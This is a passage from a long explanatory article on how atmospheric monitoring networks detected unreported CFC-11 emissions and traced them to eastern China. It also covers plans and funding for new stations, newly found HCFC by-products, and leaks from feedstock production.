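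The team then held emissions at their 2012 level, and the simulated concentration of CFC-11 fell faster than the measured one. The difference between the hemispheres did not grow in any of these simulations. So winds alone could not explain the measurements, but the team said the real rise in emissions might be up to 50 per cent smaller than 13 Gg.

This allowance proved too large. In his 2020 talk, Montzka said that the original runs of one model had exaggerated the effect of winds, which explained less than 10 per cent of the rise, though he marked this result as unpublished. The following year, Chipperfield and colleagues also judged it unlikely that winds had caused about half of the increase. After correcting for winds, they estimated the rise at 13 ± 7 Gg between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, the same central figure as the earlier estimate but with a wider margin of error.

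The emissions might also have come from old CFC-11 that was escaping faster. Montzka and colleagues calculated that, if governments had reported production correctly, the share of the bank leaking each year would have had to roughly double to match the emissions they had derived. NOAA's account gives the rise as from 3.5 to 7 per cent a year. Demolishing old buildings releases some CFC-11, but these emissions should grow only slowly and start in developed countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s. But US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. A revived trade in old gas was also unlikely, because NOAA believed little CFC-11 remained in stockpiles outside foam.

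The weak point in this argument is the size of the bank, which nobody knows well. Chipperfield and colleagues cite one analysis that gives a range of 900 to 2,300 Gg for 2018, but they still concluded that faster leakage had not caused the increase. Megan Lickley and colleagues later updated their own estimates of leakage from banks and found about 20 Gg of CFC-11 emissions that leakage could not explain, the trade publication Cooling Post reported.

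Chemical plants can also make CFC-11 by accident, for instance while producing HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues expected the quantity to be fairly small and the plants to capture most or all of it for recycling or destruction. They offered no measurements to support this, so it is the least tested of their arguments. Natural sources such as volcanoes can be ruled out more easily, because air trapped in old polar snow from before the industrial production of CFC-11 contains essentially none of it.

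By elimination, the most likely explanation was unreported new production. The paper says its results "suggest" this, which is a fair word because the authors had no direct evidence of a factory. Butler was less careful when he nominated the team for a research prize in Colorado. He wrote of "irrefutable evidence" that emissions had risen and said the team had found faster leakage from the bank to be impossible, though the paper calls it improbable.

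### Why detection took five years

Emissions began to rise in 2013. *Nature* received the paper on 7 November 2017, accepted it on 19 March 2018 and published it online on 16 May. Review and publication therefore took about six months of a detection delay of more than five years.

The estimate for 2013 was only about 5 Gg above the earlier average, and its full uncertainty, which includes disagreement between instruments, was also about 5 Gg. The limited number of sampling sites alone left an uncertainty of only 1.5 to 3 Gg in a year's emissions, small enough for a rise of 13 Gg to be obvious within a year. The increase became unmistakable in 2014, but NOAA could not calculate that year's emissions until the middle of 2015.

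The team had most of the basic evidence by 2016. *On the uneven decline of atmospheric CFC-11*, the slides for a talk that year by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, showed the slowdown in all three NOAA systems and the wider difference between the hemispheres. The team calculated that emissions had risen by 30 per cent, or about 18 Gg a year. But in the subtitle they still asked whether the cause might be "variations in atmospheric transport and/or loss".

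The sampling uncertainty did not account for unusual winds. A model in the same slides showed that the amount of CFC-11 descending from the stratosphere could differ from normal by as much as 16 Gg in a year, almost the size of the signal. A strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had also disturbed the circulation in late 2015 and early 2016. According to the slides, the winds were unlikely to explain the whole signal, but how much they did explain was unknown.

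The team also found a violation hard to believe. In their slides, they called such a large increase very difficult to understand, given how well countries had complied with the treaty. In Colorado Public Radio's *NOAA Boulder research banned ozone depleting chemical on the rise* (2018), Montzka called it "the most surprising and unexpected thing" he had observed in 27 years of measurements. Scientists had expected the CFC-11 problem to be going away.

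According to Butler, the team first checked that the slowdown was not a measurement error, then used the three-dimensional models to separate the effect of the winds from that of emissions. The models pointed to higher emissions but might have been wrong, so the team looked for evidence that did not depend on them. They examined data from nearly a dozen remote observatories and found a revealing change only at Mauna Loa. A specialist at the UK Met Office then traced where the air had come from, and Lambert Kuijpers, an expert on industrial uses of these gases, helped them assess the bank.

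The 2016 slides contain neither the Mauna Loa correlations nor the simulations in the paper, so the team probably did much of this work between the talk and the submission. The wait also improved the result. The team lowered its estimate of the rise in emissions from 18 to 13 Gg. Unusual winds had much less effect in 2017, according to the models, yet the decline was still slow.

Part of the delay comes from the method itself. Chipperfield and colleagues say the uncertainty from winds is largest over a single year and shrinks when scientists average over three to five years. More precise instruments would not have removed that delay. Measurements closer to the source could have shortened it, because a strong pollution plume is much easier to detect than a small change in the global average.

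The delay did limited harm. By the end of 2018, emissions since 2013 had exceeded their earlier average by a total of about 70 Gg. According to an assessment that Chipperfield and colleagues cite, if emissions had continued at the higher level, ozone-depleting chlorine would have taken about 7 years longer to return to its 1980 level in the middle latitudes and about 20 years longer over the poles. If the team had warned the public in 2016, it would have been right that emissions had risen, but it would have overstated the amount and could not yet have said which part of the world to search.

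## Tracing the emissions to eastern China, and the state of the networks since

The air samples from Mauna Loa pointed to eastern Asia, but Hawaii is too far from the Asian coast for them to show which country had released the CFC-11. A year later, in a paper published in *Nature* in May 2019, Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and an international team identified the country using records from two island stations much nearer the source. Gosan, on Jeju Island in South Korea, belongs to AGAGE. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs the other station, on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan.

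*How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the team for Dialogue Earth, describes how they looked for clues in measurements from around the world after the 2018 paper. Most stations are in North America and Europe, and their readings were consistent with the expected gradual decline in nearby emissions. But at Gosan and Hateruma, the spikes in CFC-11 that appear when polluted air passes over had been growing since 2013.

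The evidence had been building up in these two records for about five years. A bigger spike can mean that emissions have risen, or only that the wind blew more directly from a factory district. Telling the difference takes a good deal of modelling, and there was little reason to do it for a gas that was supposed to be disappearing.

### From spikes to a map

Rigby's team used inverse modelling. They subtracted the background from each reading and tried to explain the rest, which the air had picked up over the previous days or weeks.

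To trace emissions to their source, researchers need to know where the air has been. A computer model releases thousands of imaginary particles from the station at the time of a reading, then moves them backwards through the recorded winds. Wherever the particles come close to the ground, the air could have picked up emissions. The model uses these contacts to calculate a footprint, a map of how much the reading would rise for each gigagram a year emitted from each grid square.

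One footprint can't locate a source, but several can if the wind changes. Suppose there are only two regions upwind. On Monday, each gigagram a year from region A adds 2 ppt to the reading and each gigagram from region B adds 0.5 ppt. By Thursday the wind has turned and the two figures are reversed. If the readings are 11 ppt and 6.5 ppt above the background, then

2*a* + 0.5*b* = 11

0.5*a* + 2*b* = 6.5

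and the only solution is 5 Gg a year from A and 2 Gg from B. If the air had crossed both regions equally on both days, the readings would have given only the combined emissions.

A real map has far more squares than two stations can tell apart, so many different maps fit the readings about equally well. Modellers therefore start from a first guess and, in the simplest version of the method, look for the emissions *x* that minimise

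*J* = Σ (measured − predicted)² / (error of measurement and model)² + Σ (*x* − first guess)² / (uncertainty of the guess)²

A map scores badly if it fails to reproduce the readings, or if it departs from the guess without good reason. The measurements largely determine the result for regions whose air often reaches a station. If a region's air rarely reaches one, the result stays close to the guess, so the researchers leave that region out of their totals. They can also test how much the guess matters by changing it. In a later update, they started once with emissions spread evenly over the land and once in proportion to population, and the results were consistent.

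Four research groups ran the calculation separately and their results agreed, so a statistical error by one group is unlikely to explain the finding. But this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four groups used the same two stations and, between them, only two models of air movement.

### An extra 7,000 tonnes a year

All four groups found that emissions from eastern China had risen. The team estimated that they rose by 7 ± 3 Gg a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, to about 13.4 Gg a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. This increase more than doubled the region's emissions and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team found no significant growth elsewhere in eastern Asia.

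The changes were largest in Shandong and Hebei, two provinces on the northern coast with more than 150 million people between them, in every version of the map. The authors cautioned that the weather patterns and the small number of stations made it hard to pinpoint sources below the level of a province, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019).

A footprint also can't show whether emissions came from a chemical plant or a demolition site. Rigby told Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, that his team had considered old buildings as a source. But the worldwide increase that earlier forecasts expected from demolition over about 20 years was smaller than the rise the team had found in eastern China alone over four or five. The team concluded that new production was the likely cause, using much the same process of elimination that Montzka and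 colleagues had used for the whole world.

### What investigators found on the ground

By then other people had already found factories that used the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with branches in the United States and Britain, began investigating as soon as the 2018 paper appeared. It used online trading platforms to contact 25 Chinese foam manufacturers and suppliers of foam ingredients. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11. The EIA's *Blowing It*, published in July 2018, called the practice "widespread and pervasive" in the production of rigid insulating foam. That November the group published laboratory tests of foam from three of the companies, and every sample contained CFC-11. The tests were valuable because the main evidence until then had been what company staff told the investigators.

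Chris Buckley and Henry Fountain of The New York Times visited Xingfu, a town in Shandong with around 1,700 businesses involved in making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Their report, *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, which Pulse Kenya republished, quotes Zhang Wenbo, a refrigerator manufacturer who had used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. "Nobody came to check what we were using, so we thought it was OK," he said. During the interview, four officials walked in and ordered his factory to close.

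The reporters also learned why demand for CFC-11 might have revived. China had been reducing the supply of HCFC-141b, the main legal chemical for blowing foam, and its price had surged. Stricter energy-efficiency rules also meant builders needed more insulation. Rigby's co-authors note that restrictions on HCFCs first took effect in 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions began to rise. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown how many manufacturers switched for this reason. If this explanation is right, the Montreal Protocol's limits on HCFCs helped create a market for CFC-11, which the protocol had already banned.

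Local officials had known about illegal production for years. A 2016 report from Shandong's environment office described it as "quite vigorous", and Shao Changying, an official there, wrote in 2017 that the foam industry was still using large volumes of illegal CFC-11. By 2015 the province had closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical. One plant made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months before the authorities shut it in 2012, according to a court verdict.

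So there was evidence of the violation outside the atmosphere as well. Inspectors had found individual plants, but their cases did not reveal that total illegal production was large enough to change the composition of the atmosphere. That total came from the monitoring networks, since the figures governments reported to UNEP showed almost no such production.

EIA estimated that emissions from Chinese foam were 10 to 12 Gg a year between 2012 and 2017, which it said would explain most of the global increase. The estimate depends on market data and on what a small number of companies said about their own use. Those companies may not have been typical, so the fact that 18 of the 21 reported illegal use doesn't show that six-sevenths of the industry broke the law. The estimate also covers all of China, while the stations at Gosan and Hateruma can observe only the east, so the 2019 paper neither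 confirms nor refutes it.

However, companies' names and addresses are much more useful to a government than a map of two provinces. EIA had a list of companies by June 2018 and gave it to the Chinese authorities before publishing. That month, UN Environment (2018), as UNEP then called itself, responded to both investigations by calling for decisive action on illegal production and more research into other causes.

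### China's inspections and objections

The Chinese government acknowledged that some companies were making and using CFC-11 illegally but denied that the scale was as large as the scientists had calculated. In August 2018 its inspectors seized about 130 tonnes of the gas and 178 tonnes of raw materials. They found CFC-11 at only 10 of the 1,172 businesses they searched, according to a government report that Caixin described. The report gave a total of 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and mid-2018.

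Fewer than 1 per cent of companies failed the government's check, while 86 per cent of those that answered EIA admitted using CFC-11. EIA's sample was small and probably included a disproportionate number of offenders. The official figure is probably too low, because staff at a factory in Hebei told EIA that they received warnings of inspections and hid their materials. The government reported that underground plants were cheap and simple to set up and could sell their product online. The number of sites where inspectors found CFC-11 is therefore a poor guide to how much the industry used.

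After the 2019 paper came out, a spokesman for the Ministry of Ecology and Environment said that earlier investigations had found no large-scale use and that the polyurethane industry's association did not support the paper's conclusion. The ministry put forward Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, who told Caixin the estimate could be off by nearly 50 per cent. He thought there were far too few stations and doubted the models, though he accepted that the paper's authors were among the best in their field.

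Yao's point about the stations was fair, but his margin of error was close to the published one, which was 3 Gg on an estimate of 7 Gg, or 43 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, emissions had risen by 4 Gg a year, about 30 times the quantity that inspectors had seized.

Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University who advises policymakers on these chemicals, objected that most of the gas stays in the foam, so emissions of 7 Gg imply far more illegal production. He asked who could be buying it all. Caixin assumed that a tenth of the gas escapes, which would put production at about 70 Gg a year. China's entire production quota for HCFC-141b was little more than 60 Gg.

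The amount of production needed to explain the emissions depends heavily on the share that escapes. If 25 to 45 per cent escapes, as Chipperfield and colleagues estimated, emissions of 7 Gg require 16 to 28 Gg of production, or between a quarter and a half of the HCFC-141b quota. That is still a large black market, but one or two dozen plants the size of the one closed in 2012 could have supplied it.

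China disputed the findings but acted on them. The ministry agreed to build a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The country's plastics processing association had already started a campaign for companies to boycott illegal foaming agents, EIA reported in 2018.

### The emissions fall again

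The same networks then showed whether the crackdown was working. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, reported that by late 2019 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1.0 per cent a year, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2017–2018. Neither network had recorded a faster decline since measurements began in the 1970s. In NOAA's data, the difference in concentration between the hemispheres shrank from 2.9 to 2.1 ppt.

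Measurements at Mauna Loa again provided evidence about the cause. In the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 there no longer rose and fell with the other pollutants from Asia. Those pollutants still varied together, and the team's weather model showed that the samples were as sensitive to emissions from eastern Asia as in earlier years. The air was therefore still bringing Asian pollution to Hawaii, but with less CFC-11.

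Sunyoung Park and colleagues published a companion study of eastern China, again based on Gosan and Hateruma. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the main results of both, in gigagrams a year:

| Period | Global emissions | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (some global figures include 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

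Annual global emissions fell by 17 ± 7 Gg. This drop is known more precisely than the table's global column suggests, because most of the uncertainty in that column comes from the lifetime of CFC-11, which has little effect on estimates of change. Eastern China's annual emissions fell by 10 ± 3 Gg, again mainly in Shandong and Hebei. Both declines were complete before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause them.

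The regional study also produced the best atmospheric evidence that someone had been making CFC-11. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of both chemicals from eastern China followed a pattern similar to that of CFC-11, with signs that production fell during 2017 and 2018. If the extra CFC-11 had come from crushed refrigerators or demolished buildings, there would be no obvious reason for carbon tetrachloride emissions to rise and fall with it. The researchers could check this years afterwards because the stations were already measuring both chemicals.

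CFC-11 production may already have been falling for a year when NOAA's discovery became public in May 2018, so the publicity may not have started the decline. Zhang told the Times that officials had first warned him about CFC-11 in 2017, and China tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018. Montzka and colleagues think the decline probably resulted from tougher enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, and credit the treaty's members with encouraging it. The publicity may still have turned a provincial campaign into a national one.

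Montzka and colleagues estimated that unreported production averaged 25 to 100 Gg a year between 2013 and 2018 and added 90 to 725 Gg to the world's bank. The range is wide because nobody knows what kinds of foam the manufacturers made or how much gas escaped during production. Emissions in 2019 might still have been 2 to 24 Gg higher than expected without the new production. If the decline in emissions continued, though, the episode would add at most 60 ppt of chlorine to the atmosphere, less than 2.5 per cent of the amount from other gases.

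### The part nobody located

Global emissions rose by about 13 Gg a year and those of eastern China by about 7 Gg, leaving about 6 Gg from elsewhere. When emissions later fell, eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the drop. The uncertainties are large enough that the true remainder might be small. But if the central estimates are right, almost half the increase came from places scientists have not identified, because they had no suitable measurements there.

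The unlocated emissions seem to have risen and fallen at about the same time as the Chinese ones, so the two may have had a common origin. Some may have come from parts of China outside the range of the stations at Gosan and Hateruma. EIA suggested another route, in which Chinese suppliers exported liquid foam ingredients with CFC-11 already mixed in. Customers abroad would have released some of the gas when they made the foam, and their emissions would have dropped when Chinese production did. China exported 415,000 tonnes of one broad class of foam ingredients between 2012 and 2016, but there is no evidence of how much contained CFC-11.

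The investigators were lucky that the factories were in eastern China. If the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, Rigby's co-authors wrote in Dialogue Earth, "the puzzle would remain unsolved". The same would have been true of factories in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. NOAA's global measurements would still have revealed the increase, and those from Mauna Loa might still have pointed to a continent, but nobody could have identified the province. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* drew the same conclusion and called for a fundamental review of the treaty's compliance monitoring.

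### Plans for new stations

The parties to the Montreal Protocol made decisions about the gaps in monitoring every year from 2023 to 2025, mostly about studying them. UNEP records that in 2024 they cited a recommendation from ozone researchers for better monitoring, "especially in under-sampled regions". They set aside US$400,000 for a first round of site evaluations, according to NRDC, an American environmental group.

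The results were ready for the parties' meeting in Nairobi in November 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* describes ten candidate sites that would fill most of the major gaps. An advisory committee gave priority to those in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East, and the centre and south of South America. The other five candidates were in Algeria, Mexico, Ecuador, Russia and Nigeria.

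Gosan and Hateruma showed that a station can measure emissions from another country. Ideally it is within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres of the sources, according to earlier slides by the Ozone Secretariat, and the wind has to blow from them for at least part of the year. The committee chose regions where it expected large future emissions, then had modellers simulate what each site would detect. This is sensible when money is short, but it makes the network a little more targeted, and a source in an unlikely place could still go unnoticed.

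An EU-funded pilot project on Bhola Island in Bangladesh showed some of the practical difficulties. Staff there collect air in flasks and send it abroad for analysis. Customs and transport problems delayed the data, and the distance between the island and the laboratory made faults slow to diagnose. Hydrocarbons from local sources interfered with the measurement of some gases, though a taller tower might have reduced this interference. The organisers concluded that it takes two years of measurements to be confident in the results.

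The project also paid for a study of how often a station needs to take samples. Alistair Manning and Luke Western started with frequent measurements from East Asia, removed most of them and checked how well the rest reproduced the known emissions. Sampling every day or every other day gave results close to those from the full record. Weekly sampling, which works well at NOAA's remote sites, misses too many plumes.

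The committee therefore recommends building up in stages. A new site would begin with two flasks a week for about six months. If the site and its staff proved suitable, the staff would sample every other day for two years, then change to daily flasks or an automatic instrument. Over five years, a station that stayed with flasks would cost $0.5 million to $1.4 million, and one with an automatic instrument would cost $1.1 million to $2.4 million. A programme of ten stations would cost $10 million to $25 million.

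The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to comply, may need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, according to the expert estimate in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Even at the highest price, ten stations for five years would cost less than 2 per cent of that.

The parties nevertheless committed very little in Nairobi. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* provides $100,000 for further site evaluation in 2026, "on an exceptional basis", and only countries that volunteer will take part. It also asks the Multilateral Fund's executive committee to take station costs into account when considering funding for pilot projects. A European grant of €4.5 million, which would pay for some but not all of the ten stations, was still pending.

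At talks in Bangkok in July 2026, the experts included regional monitoring in their estimate of the fund's needs. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted to keep it in, while the United States and several other donors complained that the overall estimates were unrealistic. The parties were due to negotiate the fund's budget at their next meeting, in Kigali, which was scheduled for 2–6 November 2026 according to RNA News' *Rwanda to host 38th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2026).

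### Money for the existing network

While the parties were discussing new stations, the US government proposed to end funding for many existing ones. The Trump administration's budget request for 2027 would cut NOAA's funding by 26 per cent and abolish its research office, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. The request would also end funding for the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, which analyses the flasks, and for the observatory at Mauna Loa.

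The administration had tried to abolish the research office the year before. Congress refused and kept the office's funding, though it moved some of the money to the National Weather Service. At a House hearing on the new request in April 2026, members of both parties objected to cuts. But the most prominent Republican critic, Brian Babin, was worried about grants for extreme weather warnings, and the strongest defence of the Boulder laboratory came from Joe Neguse, the Democrat who represents the area. A gas-monitoring network has few natural defenders because its benefits are spread across the world and in most years its measurements show nothing alarming.

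NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told the hearing that the agency would transfer much of its internal research to other offices and that the real cuts would fall on research outside NOAA. This plan would only partly protect the laboratory, because Geoffrey Dutton and several other scientists who worked on the CFC-11 measurements also have posts at a joint institute with the University of Colorado. Earlier that April, a pause in federal grants had forced the laboratory to furlough staff, who returned to work after the government released the money on 16 April.

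A short interruption does little harm to a record of global average CFC-11, since its concentration changes slowly, but a longer one could be serious. If NOAA had stopped sampling in 2012, AGAGE would probably still have noticed that the decline was slowing, but it would have had no independent network to help rule out a calibration error and no autumn samples from Mauna Loa to suggest where to look.

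The planned stations would also depend on the existing laboratories. The Ozone Secretariat wants them to use the calibration scales of NOAA and AGAGE, and only a few facilities in the world can analyse the flasks. The Secretariat estimates that these facilities can take about 2,000 more samples a year. Ten stations sampling every other day would use more than 1,800 of that spare capacity.

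## Gases and leaks that no inventory had recorded

CFC-11 was on the networks' list of gases from the start, and official inventories covered it, even if they were wrong. HCFC-132b was in no public inventory. *Unexpected nascent atmospheric emissions of three ozone-depleting hydrochlorofluorocarbons* (Vollmer, Mühle and colleagues, 2021) reported the first detection of it in the air and estimated that 1.1 Gg had escaped in 2019. The paper also updated the records of two related gases, HCFC-133a and HCFC-31, which other researchers had first reported in 2014 and 2015.

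None of the three gases has a known use. Their physical properties would suit refrigeration, but concerns about toxicity and cancer have kept them out of consumer products. There were no sales figures, so measuring the air was the only way to learn how much was escaping.

### A history from stored air

The longest continuous record of HCFC-132b comes from Jungfraujoch, a research station in the Swiss Alps, and begins only in 2013. For earlier years, the team used the Cape Grim Air Archive, which holds more than 120 air samples collected at a station in Tasmania since 1978. They also used stored air from California, Colorado and the Swiss Alps, and weekly samples from a South Korean base in Antarctica.

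A tank filled with air in 1985 still holds that year's trace gases, including those nobody had thought to measure, as long as they don't react with the container. The team analysed old and new air with the same type of instrument and compared both with the same standards, so they could join the results into one record and use AGAGE's 12-box model to work out past emissions.

| Gas | First detectable | Average emissions, 2016–2019 (Gg a year) | Lifetime (years) | East Asian share |
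|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-132b | late 1990s | 0.97 | 3.5 | about 95% |
| HCFC-133a | before 1978 | 2.3 | 4.6 | about 80% |
| HCFC-31 | late 1990s | 0.71 | 1.2 | no estimate |

HCFC-132b was absent from the air before 1995, which suggests that all of it is man-made. In the northern hemisphere it rose to 0.15 ppt by 2013, fell until 2016 and reached 0.17 ppt by the end of 2019. Southern concentrations were always lower and rose later, so the sources must have been mainly in the north. The archive doesn't go back far enough to test whether HCFC-133a is also entirely man-made, because the gas was already present in the oldest samples.

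Even concentrations this small need continuing emissions to sustain them. By a rough calculation, 0.15 ppt of HCFC-132b throughout the atmosphere would weigh about 3.6 Gg. With a lifetime of 3.5 years, about 1 Gg disappears each year, so somebody must release that much annually to keep the concentration steady.

The changes in emissions over time also hinted at their source. Banks leak slowly, and impurities in commercial refrigerants tend to follow the refrigerants' smooth trend. But emissions of these three gases rose and fell within a few years, those of HCFC-133a most of all. Vollmer and colleagues concluded that the gases were most likely escaping from chemical plants where they formed as by-products, though they could not exclude an unreported use.

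The most likely source was the production of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant. In one widely used process, manufacturers react trichloroethylene with hydrogen fluoride to replace chlorine atoms with fluorine. HCFC-132b and HCFC-133a can both form during the reaction. HCFC-132b has three isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement, which this process is unlikely to produce. The team looked for all three in the air at Dübendorf, near Zurich, with instruments that could detect about 0.005 ppt, and found none. This result is consistent with HFC-134a production being the source but doesn't prove it.

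### Shandong, Shanghai and Lyon

The station at Gosan in South Korea recorded frequent spikes of HCFC-132b and HCFC-133a, some as high as 4 ppt. The East Asian shares in the table come from inverse modelling of those spikes. Eastern China alone accounted for about half of the world's HCFC-132b emissions and 43 per cent of its HCFC-133a emissions. The totals for East Asia are less certain because they depend on western China, whose air Gosan samples poorly.

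Emissions of HCFC-132b were strongest in Shandong and southern Hebei, the same area as the CFC-11 emissions, while emissions of HCFC-133a were strongest around Shanghai. This separation is hard to explain if both gases come from HFC-134a plants. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the leaks depend heavily on how each plant operates, which would also explain why emissions fluctuated while world production of HFC-134a kept growing.

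Better evidence for the link came from Europe. Two or three times a year, polluted air brought HCFC-132b or HCFC-133a to Jungfraujoch or to Monte Cimone in Italy. These spikes were too irregular for the inverse model, so the team used a simpler method that averages the readings according to where the air had been. The resulting map pointed to the area around Lyon in south-eastern France.

The HCFC-132b spikes stopped in early 2017, and the HCFC-133a spikes became rarer. In the first quarter of that year, a plant at Pierre-Bénite, near Lyon, stopped making HFC-134a. The team offers this only as a possible explanation, but the place and date fit. The one remaining European HFC-134a plant, near Frankfurt, seemed to emit some HCFC-133a but almost no HCFC-132b.

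Total emissions of the three gases from 1978 to 2019 did about as much damage to ozone as 1.5 Gg of CFC-11 would have. That is small compared with the CFC-11 episode, in which emissions rose by about 13 Gg a year. But HCFC-132b had been in the air for about 20 years before anyone reported it. Analysing stored air later filled in the record for those years but did not shorten the delay. If the gas had been as destructive as CFC-11, the delay would have been much more serious.

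### Picking unknown compounds out of a spectrum

Chemists already knew HCFC-132b as an industrial compound, so the team could work out in advance what to look for. The team used AGAGE's ordinary Medusa instruments, which record only chosen fragments and can therefore miss a compound that nobody suspects.

There could be many such compounds. *Expanding Atmospheric Surveillance* (Constantin, Begley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official scientific assessment of ozone depletion lists more than 780 substances with their effects on ozone and climate, but that researchers have measured the atmospheric concentrations of only about 70. Constantin, Begley and their colleagues at Empa, the Swiss materials research institute that runs the Jungfraujoch measurements, are developing non-target screening, which aims to identify every compound in a sample with little or no prior idea of what is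 there.

The method needs a different detector, a time-of-flight mass spectrometer, which accelerates all the charged fragments and times their flight. Light fragments arrive before heavy ones, so the instrument can record every mass in its range (24 to 300 units at Empa). The usual next step would be to compare the fragments with a library of known spectra. One leading library contains over 250,000 spectra, but only for compounds that somebody has already analysed.

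Empa's program, ALPINAC, reconstructs the chemical formulas without a library. *Automated fragment formula annotation for electron ionisation, high resolution mass spectrometry* (Guillevic, Guillevic and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The program first groups fragments that leave the chromatograph at the same moment, since they probably come from one compound or a few. For each fragment, it then lists every combination of atoms whose total mass matches the measurement within its margin of error, which averages about 0.006 units.

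For example, the candidate formulas for a fragment with a measured mass of 68.995 include CF₃ (68.995), C₃HO₂ (68.997) and C₅H₉ (69.070). The measurement rules out C₅H₉ but can't distinguish CF₃ from C₃HO₂.

The program then compares these candidates with those for the group's other fragments. A small fragment should be part of a larger one from the same molecule. If a heavier fragment in the group looks like C₂F₅, then CF₃ fits inside it, but C₃HO₂ does not, because it contains hydrogen and oxygen. The program discards formulas that fit badly.

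Isotopes provide another check. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh 35 units and the rest 37, so a fragment with one chlorine atom produces a second peak two units higher and about a third as large. ALPINAC calculates the pattern each formula should produce, ranks the formulas by how well they fit the peaks and keeps adding the best ones until they account for most of the signal. Finally, it proposes whole molecules based on the largest fragments, because the intact molecule is missing from about 40 per cent of spectra of this kind.

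Guillevic and colleagues tested the program on more than 50 known compounds. For over 90 per cent of these compounds, more than 90 per cent of the formulas it assigned to fragments were correct. Constantin and colleagues have since used it on routine air samples and found more than 80 persistent halogenated compounds (containing elements such as fluorine or chlorine) that nobody had identified there before.

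Despite its name, screening can detect only compounds that get through the cold trap and the chromatograph, as with the Medusa. The program makes most of its mistakes with compounds that leave few fragments or show no isotope pattern. Fluorine is especially difficult because all natural fluorine atoms have the same mass, and many of the gases of interest contain a lot of it.

Isomers share a formula, so even a correct formula doesn't identify a compound. HCFC-132b and its three isomers, for example, are all C₂H₂Cl₂F₂. To be certain, chemists need to run a pure sample of the suspected compound through the same instrument. They also need a calibration standard to measure how much is in the air.

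Instruments can also miss a gas that leaves the chromatograph at the same time as another. HCFC-31 comes out with the far more abundant CFC-12 on ageing columns of the type AGAGE uses, so the stations don't measure it. Vollmer and colleagues had to analyse flask samples in laboratories with other columns, and without station measurements they had no regional estimate for HCFC-31.

Empa saves the full raw signal from its time-of-flight instruments, so researchers can search old files for a compound they learn about later. If the air went only through a conventional instrument, they need a stored sample to look for that compound.

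### Leaks that the treaty allows

The Montreal Protocol restricts all three of Vollmer's gases, but their presence in the air did not show that anyone had broken it. Emissions totals estimated from air measurements also include leaks from banks, which the treaty doesn't limit, and losses during chemical production, which it mainly urges governments to minimise. Vollmer and colleagues therefore warn that it is difficult to prove a violation from such totals.

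The exemption for feedstocks depended on the assumption that very little would escape. In 1994 the treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of what they produced, and expected total losses to decline by 2000. The forecast was reasonable because a major use of carbon tetrachloride was to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which manufacturers were about to abandon.

Use of ozone-depleting feedstocks rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. Companies now use these feedstocks to make HFCs and the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) that are replacing them. They also use the feedstocks to make plastics, including the non-stick coating PTFE and a polymer for electric-car batteries.

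Typically, 3.6 per cent of production escapes: 2.5 points while plants make the feedstock, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6 when other plants convert it into the final product. That loss rate is about seven times what the advisers assumed, and feedstock use is 2.6 times what it was in 2000. Together, the two factors make leakage roughly 19 times what the old assumption would have implied for 2000.

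Carbon tetrachloride exposed the mistake. Governments had ended its emissive uses by 2010, so emissions after that should have had three main parts:

*E* = *f* × *P* + *B* + *L*

Here *P* is the amount of carbon tetrachloride that factories make as feedstock, and *f* is the fraction of it that escapes. *B* is the amount that forms by accident, mainly during PVC production, and *L* is the amount that still leaks from landfills and old industrial sites. With *f* at 0.5 per cent, the three parts added up to much less than the several tens of gigagrams a year that scientists calculated from air measurements between 2010 and 2023.

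Researchers closed the gap by raising *f*, the share of production that leaks, from 0.5 to 4.3 per cent. A later analysis attributed 2 percentage points of the 4.3 to production and 2.3 to use as feedstock.

A correction like this can be wrong because any error in the other terms ends up in *f*. If landfills leak more than researchers think, the estimate for feedstock plants will be too high. One large item in the budget is also still vague. For 2022, Reimann and colleagues put by-product emissions at 5 Gg and assigned another 21 Gg to old sites and unexplained sources.

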